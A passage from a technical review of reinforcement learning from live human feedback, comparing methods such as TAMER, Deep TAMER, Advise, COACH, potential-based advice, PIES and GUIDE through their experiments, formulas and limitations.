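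| Method | Lines cleared at game 3 | Lines cleared at peak | Games to reach peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | about 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |
| Cross-entropy search | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |

The genetic algorithm, which breeds new sets of weights from the best earlier ones, eventually scored almost 9,000 times higher than TAMER. Cross-entropy search, which repeatedly samples new weights near the best ones found so far, scored more than 5,000 times higher, but neither method had learned anything by the time TAMER's trainers finished.

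The advantage at game 3 is real but less clear than it looks in the table. According to the paper's text, policy iteration started from hand-set weights that already cleared about 30 lines a game, which is hard to reconcile with its table entry of about 0. One version of relational reinforcement learning had reached about 42 lines by its third game, but its designers rejected it because it then got worse. The figures also come from separate projects, so the table compares whole systems and not just sources of reward.

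Knox and Stone made a closer comparison in Mountain Car, where they ran Sarsa with the same type of model that TAMER used, but with the task's coded reward. They tuned one version for the best total reward after 3 episodes and another for the best total after 20. Nineteen people each trained three TAMER agents for 20 episodes, with the first agent as practice. AI students were also instructed to drive the car themselves until they knew what a nearly optimal run looked like.

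On average, the TAMER agents beat the Sarsa agent tuned for 3 episodes throughout the run. They beat the one tuned for 20 episodes for the first five episodes, after which that agent caught up. Over the whole run, the TAMER agents needed less total time than either Sarsa agent. Agents trained by the five best trainers consistently outperformed both Sarsa agents, while those trained by the five worst did somewhat worse than the Sarsa agent tuned for 20 episodes. Knox and Stone chose these groups by their results over all three runs, so the gap partly reflects luck.

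These curves leave out the preparation for both methods. Tuning Sarsa took at least fifty rounds of adjusting one setting at a time and rerunning the agent. TAMER's trainers had a practice run, and some also had the driving session. Including the tuning episodes would probably favour TAMER by more than the graphs do, but a comparison by human time would favour Sarsa.

Knox and Stone wrote that at least a fourth of the trainers on each task could not program. That fits Tetris, but in Mountain Car only four of the 19 trainers (21%) lacked a computer science background. Those four did as well as the other 15 or slightly better. Four people are enough to show that training an agent doesn't require a computer science degree, but too few to compare the groups.

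### Why trainers lead early and fall behind later

The early lead comes from the trainer's foresight. A Tetris trainer who punishes a placement for leaving a hole warns the agent of trouble that would otherwise show up many pieces later. Because Tetris is so random, an agent with only a coded reward may need hundreds of games to tell bad placements from bad luck.

The advantage shrinks because trainers stop giving feedback. In Tetris, the amount of feedback dropped sharply after the third game, and most trainers gave none after the fifth, saying they didn't think they could make the agent play any better. The policy was fixed from then on. A coded reward keeps distinguishing slightly better play from slightly worse for as long as the program runs, and the genetic algorithm used it for 3,000 games. Trainers are also limited by their own knowledge, because they can approve only of behaviour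 they recognise as good.

Human limits don't explain the whole gap in Tetris, though. Some of the programs that cleared hundreds of thousands of lines used the same kind of weighted sum over board features, so the features allowed excellent play. Knox and Stone suspected that part of the cause was their learning rule, which corrects the weights a little after each placement the trainer judges and never changes its step size. The best they could get from Sarsa, which learns in a similar way, was about 30 lines a game after hundreds of games with the coded reward. Among learners of this type, human feedback led to better play both early on and at the peak. The far stronger programs evaluated whole policies over many games, and nobody in the comparison tried that kind of search with a model of human approval.

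Mountain Car is therefore the better evidence for the pattern, though the late advantage of coded reward was small there. A well-tuned Sarsa agent caught up with the average trainer's agent and overtook the worst trainer's. Knox and Stone concluded that human feedback should carry more weight early and coded reward later. In 2010 they combined the two and got better results than with either alone.

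### The cost of ignoring the future

Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2013), in *Teaching Agents with Human Feedback*, acknowledged that the trainer must micromanage an agent that considers only immediate approval. Such an agent learns which steps earn praise but not what they are for, so it has no goal to guide it to another route if someone blocks the usual one.

Knox and Stone wanted the agent to consider future reward without learning to circle for praise. They repeated the grid experiment with 107 trainers, but this time the agent returned to the start after reaching the goal and the task continued. Reaching the goal no longer ended the praise, so circling lost its advantage. Agents with γ = 0.99 had the highest rate of complete success, although the differences among values of γ below 1 were not statistically significant.

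The far-sighted agents had also learned more than a single route to the goal. Knox and Stone started each of the 19 agents that had succeeded with γ = 0.99 from ten different squares off the best path, and 18 reached the goal from all ten. When an obstacle blocked the path just before the goal, nine of the 19 found another way round, but no agent trained with γ below 0.9 did.

This required the program to recalculate the value of all 30 squares about forty times per step, which would be impossible in a large task. When Knox and Stone used a program that mostly updated squares near the robot, the median time to first reach the goal rose from 70 steps to 250. Praise made the familiar squares look valuable, so the robot stayed among them and the trainer never got a chance to reward it near the goal. Short-sighted learning therefore remained the practical choice for larger tasks.

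### Deep TAMER and Atari Bowling

The original TAMER needed hand-chosen features, such as column heights. In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) set out to make it learn from screen images, using the Atari game Bowling. Two successive frames contain 51,200 numbers, but a trainer gives only about a thousand signals in 15 minutes, which is too few for a large neural network to learn to interpret the images.

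Warnell and colleagues therefore trained the visual part of the network beforehand, without the human trainer. They recorded frames from random play and trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, to reduce each pair of frames to 100 numbers. They then froze the compressing half. Live training updated only a small network on top of it, which had two layers of 16 units and one output for each of the four actions.

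Unlike TAMER, which learned from each example once, Deep TAMER stored every feedback signal with the steps it might refer to and kept learning from it. Trainers gave feedback about once every 25 steps, and the program updated from the stored feedback every 10 steps, as well as immediately after each new signal.

The remaining change was to the error that the program tries to reduce. For each step that a signal might refer to, the loss is

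w × (Ĥ(s, a) − h)²,

where w is the credit for that step. In the Mountain Car example, TAMER blended predictions of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 into 0.5 and corrected the blend. Deep TAMER would push each of the three towards 1 separately. The difference is clearest when the blend happens to equal h. TAMER then changes nothing, even if the individual predictions are far apart, while Deep TAMER still adjusts them.

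Nine people trained agents with Deep TAMER and nine with the original TAMER. Each played two games of Bowling, practised giving feedback for 10 minutes and then trained a new agent for 15 minutes. On average, the Deep TAMER agents passed their trainers' scores after 7 minutes, and by the end they had passed the score of a professional game tester. Six of the nine Deep TAMER trainers ended with an agent that played better than they did. The original TAMER learned nothing useful, and neither did two deep reinforcement learning methods, Double DQN and A3C, in the same 15 minutes. Even after days of training, several such methods scored only 35 to 70 points out of a possible 270.

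That is a striking result for 15 minutes of button presses, but Bowling suits a trainer unusually well. A player makes only a few decisions that matter for each ball, and the result is visible within seconds. Trainers tended to wait for it before pressing a button, typically 2 to 4 seconds after the throw or spin they were judging. Because they were often reporting a result they had just seen, the foresight that helped in Tetris probably mattered less. It helped more that the program matched feedback to roughly the right actions. Warnell and colleagues spread credit evenly over a window reaching back 4 seconds. Agents trained by eight people did worse with a delay distribution from the 2009 TAMER paper, which favours more recent steps.

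The comparison with TAMER also does not show which change was responsible for the difference in results. Warnell and colleagues did not test the network, the stored feedback and the new loss separately. The original TAMER used a simple weighted sum, which they considered inadequate for images. They tested only one game, citing the difficulty of collecting human data.

Later researchers have used Deep TAMER mostly as a baseline or a component. Deep TAMER cannot use a coded reward, even when a good one exists. In *DQN-TAMER* (2018), Arakawa and colleagues added a second learner that trains on the coded reward, and let predicted approval influence the choice of action. The survey *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) describes the improvement over Deep TAMER in grid worlds as slight. The feedback came from a simulated trainer, so the tests don't show whether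 the improvement would hold with real people's delays and lapses.

Deep TAMER also has to compare every available action, which rules out tasks where an action is a continuous quantity, such as a steering angle. *GUIDE* (2024) presents a system that combines live feedback with coded reward, and uses a rebuilt Deep TAMER as the baseline. In the rebuilt version, one network estimates the feedback and another learns to output the action with the highest estimate. The comparison therefore tests Deep TAMER's central idea in a newer implementation, not the original program that learned to bowl.

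## Reading feedback as a judgement of the agent's policy

Trainers may judge an action against what the agent usually does, so the same action could reasonably earn praise early in training and criticism later. An owner might praise a puppy for coming on the third call but scold the grown dog for being just as slow. TAMER and Deep TAMER instead treat an action as deserving the same feedback throughout training. If a program averages the early praise with the later criticism, the two cancel out and it learns nothing from either.

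### An experiment with a virtual dog

Cobot's users and the Tetris trainers gave less feedback over time, which could reflect a rising standard or boredom. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) looked for praise turning into blame, which boredom can't explain. They recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without stepping on green ones. A "bad" dog walked straight through the green squares, an "alright" dog went around them by a needlessly long route, and a "good" dog took the shortest safe route.

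Each participant watched three walks and rated every step on a slider from −50 to 50. The ratings had no effect, because the researchers had programmed the walks in advance. The first two walks differed between groups, but the third was always "alright". The ratings for the first step of that third walk were as follows:

| Dog's first two walks | Mean rating | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
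| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to praise the step if the dog had behaved badly before and to punish it otherwise. Feedback from the first group differed significantly from that of each other group (p < 0.01).

The middle row is harder to explain. That dog behaved as it always had, so a judgement relative to its usual behaviour should have been near zero, and higher than the judgement of the dog that had got worse. Perhaps these participants were punishing it for ignoring their earlier ratings. The result also concerns a single step in one small grid, and the researchers had told participants beforehand how good their dog was. The paper doesn't report how many people took part.

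### Advise: counting approvals and disapprovals

Another objection to treating feedback as reward is that nobody knows how many points a "right" is worth. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, avoided the conversion by using each label as evidence about which action is best. If a trainer labels actions correctly with probability C, and d is the number of approvals of an action minus the number of disapprovals, their system, Advise, gives the probability that the action is right as

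C^d / (C^d + (1 − C)^d).

This is Bayes' rule with even prior odds. With C at 0.8 and d at 2, the probability is 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94. The probability is 0.5 if there are as many approvals as disapprovals, or if the trainer is guessing, however many labels they give.

The agent also learns from the task's coded reward and estimates the chance that each action is best. Advise multiplies the two sets of probabilities and rescales the products to add up to 1. Suppose the agent can go left or right, and it estimates from its own experience that left has a 0.3 chance of being best and right has a 0.7 chance. The trainer has approved left twice and hasn't commented on right. Advise assumes that the trainer has one best action in mind, so the approvals of left count against right, and the probabilities from feedback are 0.94 for left and 0.06 for right. The products are about 0.28 and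 0.04, so after rescaling, the agent chooses left 87% of the time.

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger. The trainer was a program with access to the best action in every state, and it made errors at a set rate. The researchers compared Advise with three other ways of using the trainer's labels. Reward shaping added the labels to the game's reward, action biasing added them only when the agent compared actions, and control sharing sometimes chose the action from the labels alone. Each pair of numbers below gives the gain in total reward over an agent with no trainer, as a share of the maximum possible reward, first for Pac-Man and then for Frogger.

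| Simulated trainer | Advise | Action biasing | Control sharing | Reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels every step, always correctly | 0.77, 0.45 | 0.58, 0.16 | 0.34, 0.07 | 0.54, 0.11 |
| Labels every step, 55% correctly | −0.01, 0.02 | −0.33, 0.05 | −2.87, −0.32 | −0.47, 0 |
| Labels 10% of steps, always correctly | 0.21, 0.16 | 0.16, 0.04 | 0.01, 0.02 | 0.14, 0.03 |
| Labels 50% of steps, 80% correctly | 0.13, 0.22 | 0.25, 0.09 | −0.18, 0.01 | 0.17, 0.05 |

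Advise beat reward shaping in seven of the eight comparisons, though some of the margins are tiny. Control sharing also uses feedback only to choose actions, yet it did worse than reward shaping in all eight. Leaving the reward function unchanged therefore does not by itself explain Advise's success.

Advise did better partly because it was given the trainer's true reliability, while the other methods ran with settings tuned for a perfect trainer. When the researchers set Advise to assume that an 80% reliable trainer was only 55% reliable, it did little better than with no trainer. Reward shaping was also a weak baseline because its bonuses were not potential-based. In Frogger, larger bonuses sent the agent into endless loops, and for this reason the researchers call the reward-shaping results "misleading" in a footnote.

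### Advise with human teachers

*Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015) repeated the Pac-Man test with 26 volunteers. Each judged recorded games in which Pac-Man paused after every move, so it was clear which action a label referred to. The researchers then trained agents with the labels, setting C to 0.7. Over 1,000 practice games on one board, agents averaged 426 points with no teacher, 444 with a simulated teacher and 462 with the volunteers. On another board, the averages were 354, 372 and 413.

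The volunteers probably did better than the simulated teacher because they accepted several good strategies, while the simulated teacher knew only one way to win and marked every other move as wrong. The result is encouraging for using Advise with real people, but it isn't evidence about reward shaping, which Cederborg and colleagues did not test.

The volunteers gave no label about 30% of the time. Agents learned better if the program counted silence as approval, even when the volunteers had been told to stay silent about poor moves. However, the recorded play was much better than random, and labelling every move "good" also worked better than labelling every move "bad". The benefit may therefore come more from the quality of the recorded play than from what people mean by silence.

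The volunteers judged recordings, so they never saw an agent improve in response to their labels. Advise cannot handle a trainer whose standard rises during training. If a trainer approves a passable action five times and then starts to expect more, it takes five disapprovals to bring the estimate back to 0.5.

### COACH: feedback as an advantage

MacGlashan and colleagues designed COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) for trainers whose standards change as the agent's behaviour changes. In an actor-critic program, the actor holds the policy and the critic estimates whether each action turned out better or worse than expected. COACH replaces the critic's estimates with the trainer's feedback.

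COACH treats feedback as an estimate of the action's advantage,

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the current policy, and V(s) is the expected return from following the current policy from state s onwards. The advantage of an action is Q(s, a) − V(s). MacGlashan and colleagues illustrate the idea with three actions. If these lead to returns of 1, 2 and 3, the middle action has an advantage of about +1 and earns praise while the agent nearly always takes the worst action. Its advantage falls to about 0 once the agent has adopted it, and to about −1 after the agent moves on to the best action, at which point the middle action earns blame.

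After each signal f, COACH changes the policy's parameters θ by

Δθ = α × f × ∇ log π(a|s),

where α is the step size and π(a|s) is the probability of choosing action a in state s. The gradient, ∇ log π(a|s), points in the direction that makes the action more likely. Praise therefore makes the action more likely, blame makes it less likely, and silence changes nothing.

Feedback can replace the advantage here because of the policy gradient theorem. Under this theorem, a program raises the return fastest by following the average of Q(s, a) × ∇ log π(a|s) over the states and actions that its policy produces. Replacing Q(s, a) with the advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), leaves this average unchanged. The probabilities of all actions in a state add up to 1, so raising some lowers others by the same total, and the V(s) terms cancel. If the trainer's feedback equals the advantage on average, the policy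 moves towards higher return without a reward function.

COACH and TAMER respond differently when a trainer's praise for a good habit fades from +1 to 0. TAMER learns to predict the feedback, so when praise falls to +0.2, its prediction for the habit falls too. If another action still has a predicted approval of 0.4, the agent eventually switches to it, although the trainer has never criticised the habit. In COACH, +0.2 still makes the habit more likely, and 0 leaves it as it is. The original TAMER also ignores silence, so the risk of losing the habit comes from weak praise. Versions of TAMER that learn from silent steps can also lose the habit once praise stops completely.

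### The TurtleBot and the simulated comparison

MacGlashan and colleagues demonstrated this unlearning on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. They used TAMER to teach it to stay still when it saw a ball and drive forward when it saw a cylinder, and they gave many rapid rewards for staying still. When both objects were in view, the robot correctly stayed still. The trainer then gave it one ordinary reward for staying still, and it drove forward.

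They also taught the robot five behaviours with COACH, each in under two minutes. The robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, and the trainer, a co-author, sent +1, +4 or −1 from a game controller. COACH applied each signal to the action taken about 0.2 seconds earlier and, with decreasing weight, to the actions before it. For +1 and −1, the weight halved about every 0.45 seconds. For +4, it took nearly four minutes to halve, so one press could reinforce a long sequence of actions.

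The trainer used the +4 button for a technique from animal training. Once the robot had learned to follow a ball, the trainer used the ball to lead it to the cylinder and then rewarded the whole approach. Afterwards the robot drove to the cylinder without the ball. TAMER learned the three simpler behaviours but failed at this one and at moving back and forth between the ball and the cylinder. However, the trainer had helped to design COACH and taught in ways that suited it, and TAMER had no equivalent of the long-lasting reward.

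A simulated comparison gave more balanced results. On an eight-by-five grid with a row of squares to avoid, MacGlashan and colleagues ran COACH, TAMER and Q-learning 99 times each with three kinds of feedback:

- **The task's own rewards.** Q-learning did best and TAMER could fail. COACH did poorly until the researchers let feedback reach earlier actions, and even then it learned more slowly than Q-learning.
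- **Fixed praise for correct actions.** TAMER did slightly better than COACH. Q-learning fell into the praise trap and avoided the goal.
- **The exact advantage of each action.** COACH did best. TAMER failed to improve in 29% of runs, and Q-learning still did badly in 14% after 100 episodes.

Each method outperformed the others when given the feedback it was designed for. The comparison therefore favours COACH only to the extent that real trainers give feedback that resembles advantages, and the dog experiment only partly supports the idea that they do. The simplified TAMER also differed slightly from the original method because, according to the paper's formula, it added up the feedback instead of learning to predict it.

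### Deep COACH

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) extends COACH to images from the video game Minecraft. Like Deep TAMER, Deep COACH compresses the images with a pretrained network and reuses stored feedback to learn. It also keeps the probabilities of the actions close together, so that a few feedback signals are enough to change which action is most likely.

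Two of the researchers trained the agent to walk to a gold block in the middle of a room and, in a second task, to patrol the walls clockwise. Deep COACH learned each task in 10 to 15 minutes from fewer than 100 feedback signals. Deep TAMER also learned to reach the block reliably, but needed many signals before its behaviour began to change. On patrol it often stopped, and in some trials it permanently forgot what it had learned. The patrol results come from only three runs per method, and the trainers had built one of the two systems. Arumugam and colleagues left tests with non-experts to future work.

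When run as a baseline, the original COACH sometimes repeated one action however much feedback it received. Najar, Sigaud and Chetouani (2020) give a reason to expect this in *Interactively Shaping Robot Behaviour with Unlabeled Human Instructions*. COACH's update shrinks as the policy becomes more certain, so a late correction can have almost no effect. With the usual way of turning preferences into probabilities, punishing an action that the agent takes 99% of the time changes its preference only a fiftieth as much as punishing one it takes half the time.

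### What the convergence result assumes

COACH is called "convergent" because, under certain conditions, its policy is guaranteed to reach a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves. The feedback must on average equal the advantage or Q(s, a). To give such feedback, a person would need to know the agent's action probabilities, which they can only estimate by watching. The agent must also pick actions at random according to its policy, but Deep COACH always takes the most probable action because random switching would confuse the trainer. The TurtleBot used a variant of the update that changes action preferences directly.

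*Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) examines other kinds of feedback. If the trainer gives the task's immediate rewards, or 1 for a correct action and 0 for an incorrect one, the original COACH can settle on a poor policy because it ignores the discount factor γ. In the paper's example, going left gives 4 and then 10, while going right gives 10 immediately. Left is better only if 4 + 10γ exceeds 10, so γ must be above 0.6, but COACH behaves as if γ were 1 and always goes left.

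Shah and colleagues' variant, E-COACH, multiplies the update at step t by γᵗ, and they prove that it converges with all three kinds of feedback. The proof for correct-or-incorrect feedback sums the infinite series 1 + γ + γ² + …, so it covers a task in which a good agent earns praise forever. If reaching the goal ends the episode, the praise trap can return. E-COACH did well with all three kinds of feedback in their own grid simulations, which used no human trainers.

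### Do these methods beat reward shaping?

Najar and colleagues wrote that policy-based methods had generally done better than reward shaping. They cited Griffith and colleagues, whose trainers were simulated, and earlier work by Knox and Stone on combining feedback with coded reward. The COACH experiments compared COACH with TAMER and with Q-learning on feedback alone. None of them added a trainer's signal to a coded reward, so they don't settle whether policy-based methods do better than reward shaping.

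Yu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Shaping Strategies in Human-in-the-loop Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, suspected that action-based and policy-based methods might have an advantage only when trainers make few mistakes and strongly influence the agent. They built a program that switches between four methods, including reward shaping and control sharing, according to the scores each produces. They found it more effective than using a single method throughout, with both simulated and real trainers, on Pac-Man and on balancing a pole on a cart. This suggests that no single method is best for every trainer and at every stage of learning. Tests with people were slow even on the small Pac-Man board, where one run took about an hour and a half.

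Harder tasks may need more than approval and disapproval. In the thesis *Interactive Reinforcement Learning from Human Language and Evaluative Feedback Through Task Decomposition*, Wang (2020), one of COACH's designers, found that complex tasks can be hard to learn directly from feedback, and combined feedback with spoken-style instructions that break a task into parts. Policy-dependent feedback also changes whenever the agent does, which could make learning unstable. Bahrpeyma's 2026 survey lists as unresolved how the speed at which such signals change relates to how stably the agent learns.

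## Adding live human feedback to a coded reward

When a task already has a coded reward that is correct but slow to learn from, a trainer can help without having to define the goal. Ideally, the agent relies on the trainer early on and on the coded reward later. Researchers have tried adding feedback to the reward, to the agent's value estimates and to its choice of actions, with very different results.

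### Eight combinations in Mountain Car

In 2010, Knox and Stone tested eight ways to combine human feedback with a coded reward, using TAMER models that people had already trained in Mountain Car. Each model, Ĥ, predicted its trainer's approval of an action and stayed fixed after training. Knox and Stone used two of the 19 trainers' models, the best and one that performed near the middle. The learner, Sarsa, estimates the return Q(s, a) from each action and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. It trained for 500 episodes on the coded reward of −1 per step.

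In the table, "better" means a higher reward than Sarsa alone, both over the whole run and in the last 100 episodes.

| Use of the feedback model | Result compared with Sarsa alone |
|---|---|
| Add Ĥ to the reward, with a fading weight | Better |
| Give Ĥ to the learner as an extra input feature | Worse |
| Set the starting values of Q from Ĥ | Slight gains, not consistent |
| Add Ĥ to Q at all times, with a constant weight | Better |
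| Add an extra action, "do what TAMER would do" | Over the whole run, better with the best trainer's model, much worse with the typical one |
| Add Ĥ to Q only when choosing an action, with a fading weight | Best overall |
| Let TAMER choose the action, with a fading probability | Better, and second in total reward |
| Turn Ĥ into a potential and add the shaping reward | Least effect |

The fading weights shrank by 2% after each episode, so by episode 400 they were at 0.03% of their starting value. The advantage in the last 100 episodes therefore came from what Sarsa itself had learned. When Knox and Stone ran Sarsa alone for 1,000 episodes, it still did worse than most of the successful combinations had done in 500. Early guidance seems to have led the agent to a better policy as well as a faster start.

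The potential had so little effect because Knox and Stone had to derive it from Ĥ, which scores actions rather than states. They set each state's potential to the highest approval Ĥ predicted for any action there. If a trainer gives +1 to the best action in every state, every state has a potential of 1, and the added reward for moving between any two states is 1 − 1, or 0. Knox and Stone concluded that feedback mostly ranks the actions available in a state and gives little information about which states are better. They noted that the trainers might instead have adapted to TAMER, which does not use information about states.

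Sarsa alone did best when every Q value started at 0, but nearly all the combinations did worse with that setting. Since each step gives a reward of −1, a value that starts at 0 can only fall. If the feedback steers the agent towards good actions, their values fall first, and the bad actions it hasn't tried look better by comparison. Knox and Stone therefore also started the values at about −120, the total reward for a fairly good run, so that the values of good actions rose as the agent tried them. The results in the table come from this setting, although the Sarsa agent used for comparison had its own best starting values.

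Knox and Stone tried four to six weights for each method that needed one and reported the best. Someone with a new task would first have to find a good weight, which takes extra practice episodes that are not counted in the results.

### Letting the trainer step in at any time

Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, tested the four successful methods on a second task, cart pole, where the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. One of the two researchers trained the feedback model. Action biasing, which biases the choice of action, and control sharing, which sometimes lets TAMER take over, again beat both Sarsa and TAMER alone. Adding Ĥ to Q at all times also worked, but significantly less well. Adding Ĥ to the reward made no significant difference, even with the best weight they tried. Action biasing and control sharing also tolerated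 a wider range of weights.

Methods did better the more directly they affected the choice of action, and worse the more they altered the learning updates. When the feedback affects only the choice of action, the agent tries the actions the trainer favours but still learns their true values from the coded reward. Feedback added to the reward changes what the agent does only by distorting those values.

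This ranking doesn't hold everywhere, since reward shaping did better than control sharing in Griffith and colleagues' tests with simulated trainers.

In these experiments the trainer had finished before Sarsa began. Knox and Stone also wanted to let a trainer step in during learning, which a weight that fades on a fixed schedule does not allow. They replaced it with a weight that depends on how recently the trainer has taught the agent in similar situations. The program keeps a trace between 0 and 1 for each feature of the situation, raises it when the feature is active during training, and lets it decay otherwise. The weight is the average trace of the currently active features multiplied by a constant. With the constant of 100 they used for action biasing in Mountain Car, an average of 0.9 gives a weight of 90, while an average of 0.05, in a part of the task where the trainer hasn't given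 feedback recently, gives a weight of 5.

One of the researchers again acted as the trainer, starting either in the first episode or after the agent had learned from the coded reward for 20 to 25 episodes. All the combinations did better than Sarsa alone, and even the weakest, control sharing with a late start in cart pole, earned almost twice Sarsa's total reward. Starting in the first episode gave more reward over the whole run. But when episodes are counted from the start of human training, the agents with a late start did better in three of four comparisons and equally well in the fourth, so their earlier learning from the coded reward was useful. Each run needed 8 to 15 minutes of live training, so each condition had only three runs, too few to show statistical significance.

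### Turning any advice into a potential

Gradually reducing the weight on human feedback protects the agent from bad advice only once that weight has faded. Potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged from the start, so researchers looked for a better way to express feedback as a potential.

Using an expert's advice directly as a potential has the opposite of the intended effect. Suppose an expert tries to encourage one action in one state by giving that state-action pair a potential of 1 and every other pair 0. With no discounting, the shaping reward is the next pair's potential minus the current pair's, so the agent receives 0 − 1 = −1 for taking the action the expert wants.

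Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015), in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, proposed to learn the potential instead. The agent trains a second set of value estimates, Φ(s, a), on the advice with its sign reversed. If the expert's reward for a step is R†, these estimates come to satisfy

Φ(s, a) = −R† + γΦ(s′, a′)

on average, so the shaping reward γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) equals R†. The agent receives the advice as the expert meant it, but in the form of a potential. On a 20-by-20 grid with the goal in the bottom-right corner, the expert rewarded every move right or down. An agent that received this reward directly found a loop of praised moves and got worse over time. With the learned potential, the agent reached the goal sooner than one with no advice.

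In *Shaping Mario with Human Advice* (2015), Harutyunyan, Brys and colleagues tried the method with people. Volunteers watched an agent play a version of Super Mario Bros at full speed for five episodes and pressed a key when it did something good. It then played 95 more episodes alone. The volunteers praised only about 45 steps per run. During the five advised episodes, agents averaged about 400 points, compared with −376 without advice. Over the whole run, they averaged 774 points with advisers who knew how the program represented the game, 677 with advisers who did not, and 470 with no advice. The difference between the two groups of advisers was not significant.

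The method does not keep its promise about the best policy, however. If the shaping reward equals the advice on average, the agent is in effect learning from the coded reward plus arbitrary advice, which is the case that the original theorem excludes. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, located the error in the proof. An ordinary potential shifts the values of all actions in a state equally, but here the potential also depends on the action, and the shaped value at time t is

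Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φₜ(s, a).

The shift differs between actions and can change their ranking, so an agent deciding at time t has to add back the potential at that time before it compares them. Harutyunyan and colleagues had concluded that there was nothing to add back, because they calculated the shift from the first step of learning, when the potential was 0.

The earlier tests had used only helpful advice, so the error had gone unnoticed. Behboudian and colleagues used a two-by-two grid in which a bad expert gave +1 for each move away from the goal. Reaching the goal also gave +1, and the discount factor γ was 0.3. If such advice is simply added to the reward, an agent next to the goal gets a higher return by stepping away and back forever, 1/(1 − 0.09) or about 1.10, than the 1 it gets by reaching the goal. With the 2015 method, the agents did not settle on the best policy, even when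 they explored more.

Adding the current potential back solved this problem, but with a good expert, the corrected agents learned more slowly than agents with no advice. Constant praise makes the potential more and more negative, so the agent adds back a lower potential for a praised action than the one that shaped its reward earlier, which discourages the action.

Behboudian and colleagues proposed a simpler method, PIES (policy invariant explicit shaping), which does not change the coded reward. The agent learns one set of values from the coded reward and another from the advice. It adds the second to the first only when choosing an action, with a weight that falls steadily to zero. PIES is close to the action biasing that had worked best in Mountain Car ten years earlier, but it adds up advice over future steps, whereas TAMER's model predicts immediate approval. A PIES agent can therefore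 get stuck repeating a loop of praised actions until the weight has faded.

PIES found the best policy with the bad expert and learned faster than Sarsa with good experts on the large grid and in cart pole. But in the two-by-two grid, the researchers had let the weight fade over 50 episodes for the good expert and 5 for the bad one. A user who doesn't know whether the advice is good can't make that choice. *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also objects that a fixed schedule wastes practice on bad advice and can drop good advice too early. The experts in the 2020 tests were also short programs, so their advice never varied as a person's would.

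### GUIDE: feedback from the position of a mouse

Action biasing and Deep TAMER both have to compare the available actions, which is hard when actions are continuous. GUIDE, from a Duke University laboratory, therefore returns to the simplest combination, adding the feedback to the coded reward at every step without a fading weight or a potential function.

Trainers rate the agent by moving a mouse up and down in a window beside the game, and the mouse's position gives a rating between −1 and 1 about twice a second. Ten minutes of training produce around 1,200 ratings, including many intermediate values that a choice between "good" and "bad" would lose. Because trainers rate continuously, the program can treat their reaction delay as constant. It matches each rating to what the agent was doing 2 seconds earlier in Bowling and 1 second earlier in the other two tasks. The researchers chose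 these delays by testing the system on themselves.

While the trainer gives ratings, a neural network learns to predict them from what the agent sees and does. After ten minutes the trainer leaves, and the network supplies the ratings for another ten.

*GUIDE* tested the system with 50 adults who knew nothing about the algorithms or the tasks. Each received $20 per session. There were three tasks:

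- **Bowling.** The agent chooses where to release the ball, when to start steering it and in which direction. Its coded reward is the number of pins that fall.
- **Find Treasure.** The agent explores a maze that it can see only in part. It receives 10 for reaching the treasure and −1 for each step, and has 15 seconds.
- **Hide-and-Seek.** The rewards are the same, but the target is a programmed opponent that runs away when the agent comes near.

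In the two mazes, agents with human feedback succeeded up to 30 percentage points more often than DDPG, the same learning algorithm without feedback. They reached DDPG's level in half the training time. In Bowling, all the methods did about equally well, with GUIDE slightly ahead of DDPG.

Across all 50 trainers, the average advantage over the rebuilt Deep TAMER was as much as 40 points. But that version of Deep TAMER learned only from human feedback, so part of the gap comes from its lack of a coded reward for finding the treasure. The comparison with DDPG is the better test of what the trainers added.

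Adding praise to the reward could have kept these agents walking in circles to collect more of it, as it did in Knox and Stone's grid, since GUIDE uses a discount factor of 0.99. The reward scale probably prevented this. Each step carries a penalty of 1 and the highest rating is 1, so even an agent that receives full praise for circling nets zero, while the treasure is still worth 10. The risk might be greater in a task without a time penalty.

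GUIDE's success doesn't overturn the 2012 finding that adding feedback to the reward is the weaker method, because nobody compared GUIDE with action biasing on these tasks. The coded rewards also differ. In cart pole the agent earns a point for every step it keeps the pole up, while in the mazes the coded reward doesn't distinguish a good step from a bad one until the agent reaches its target, so feedback has more to add in the mazes. After two minutes of training in Find Treasure, agents with human feedback explored the maze faster than DDPG agents, but by the end their rates were similar.

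The researchers also trained agents with a dense reward that an expert had written for the two mazes. It rewards exploring until the target comes into view, and then getting closer to it. *GUIDE* describes this reward as an upper bound on what human feedback could achieve, since it gives the same kind of guidance without noise or delay.

### Differences between the 50 trainers

Before training, each person took six short tests of reaction time, judging alignment by eye, predicting a ball's movement, mentally rotating shapes, fitting shapes together and recognising a maze from a video. Agents trained by the 15 highest scorers did better than average and came closer to matching the expert's reward. Scores for mental rotation and fitting shapes together best predicted how well an agent did. Faster reactions were associated with better results in Hide-and-Seek, where a late rating is more likely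 to be applied to the wrong action.

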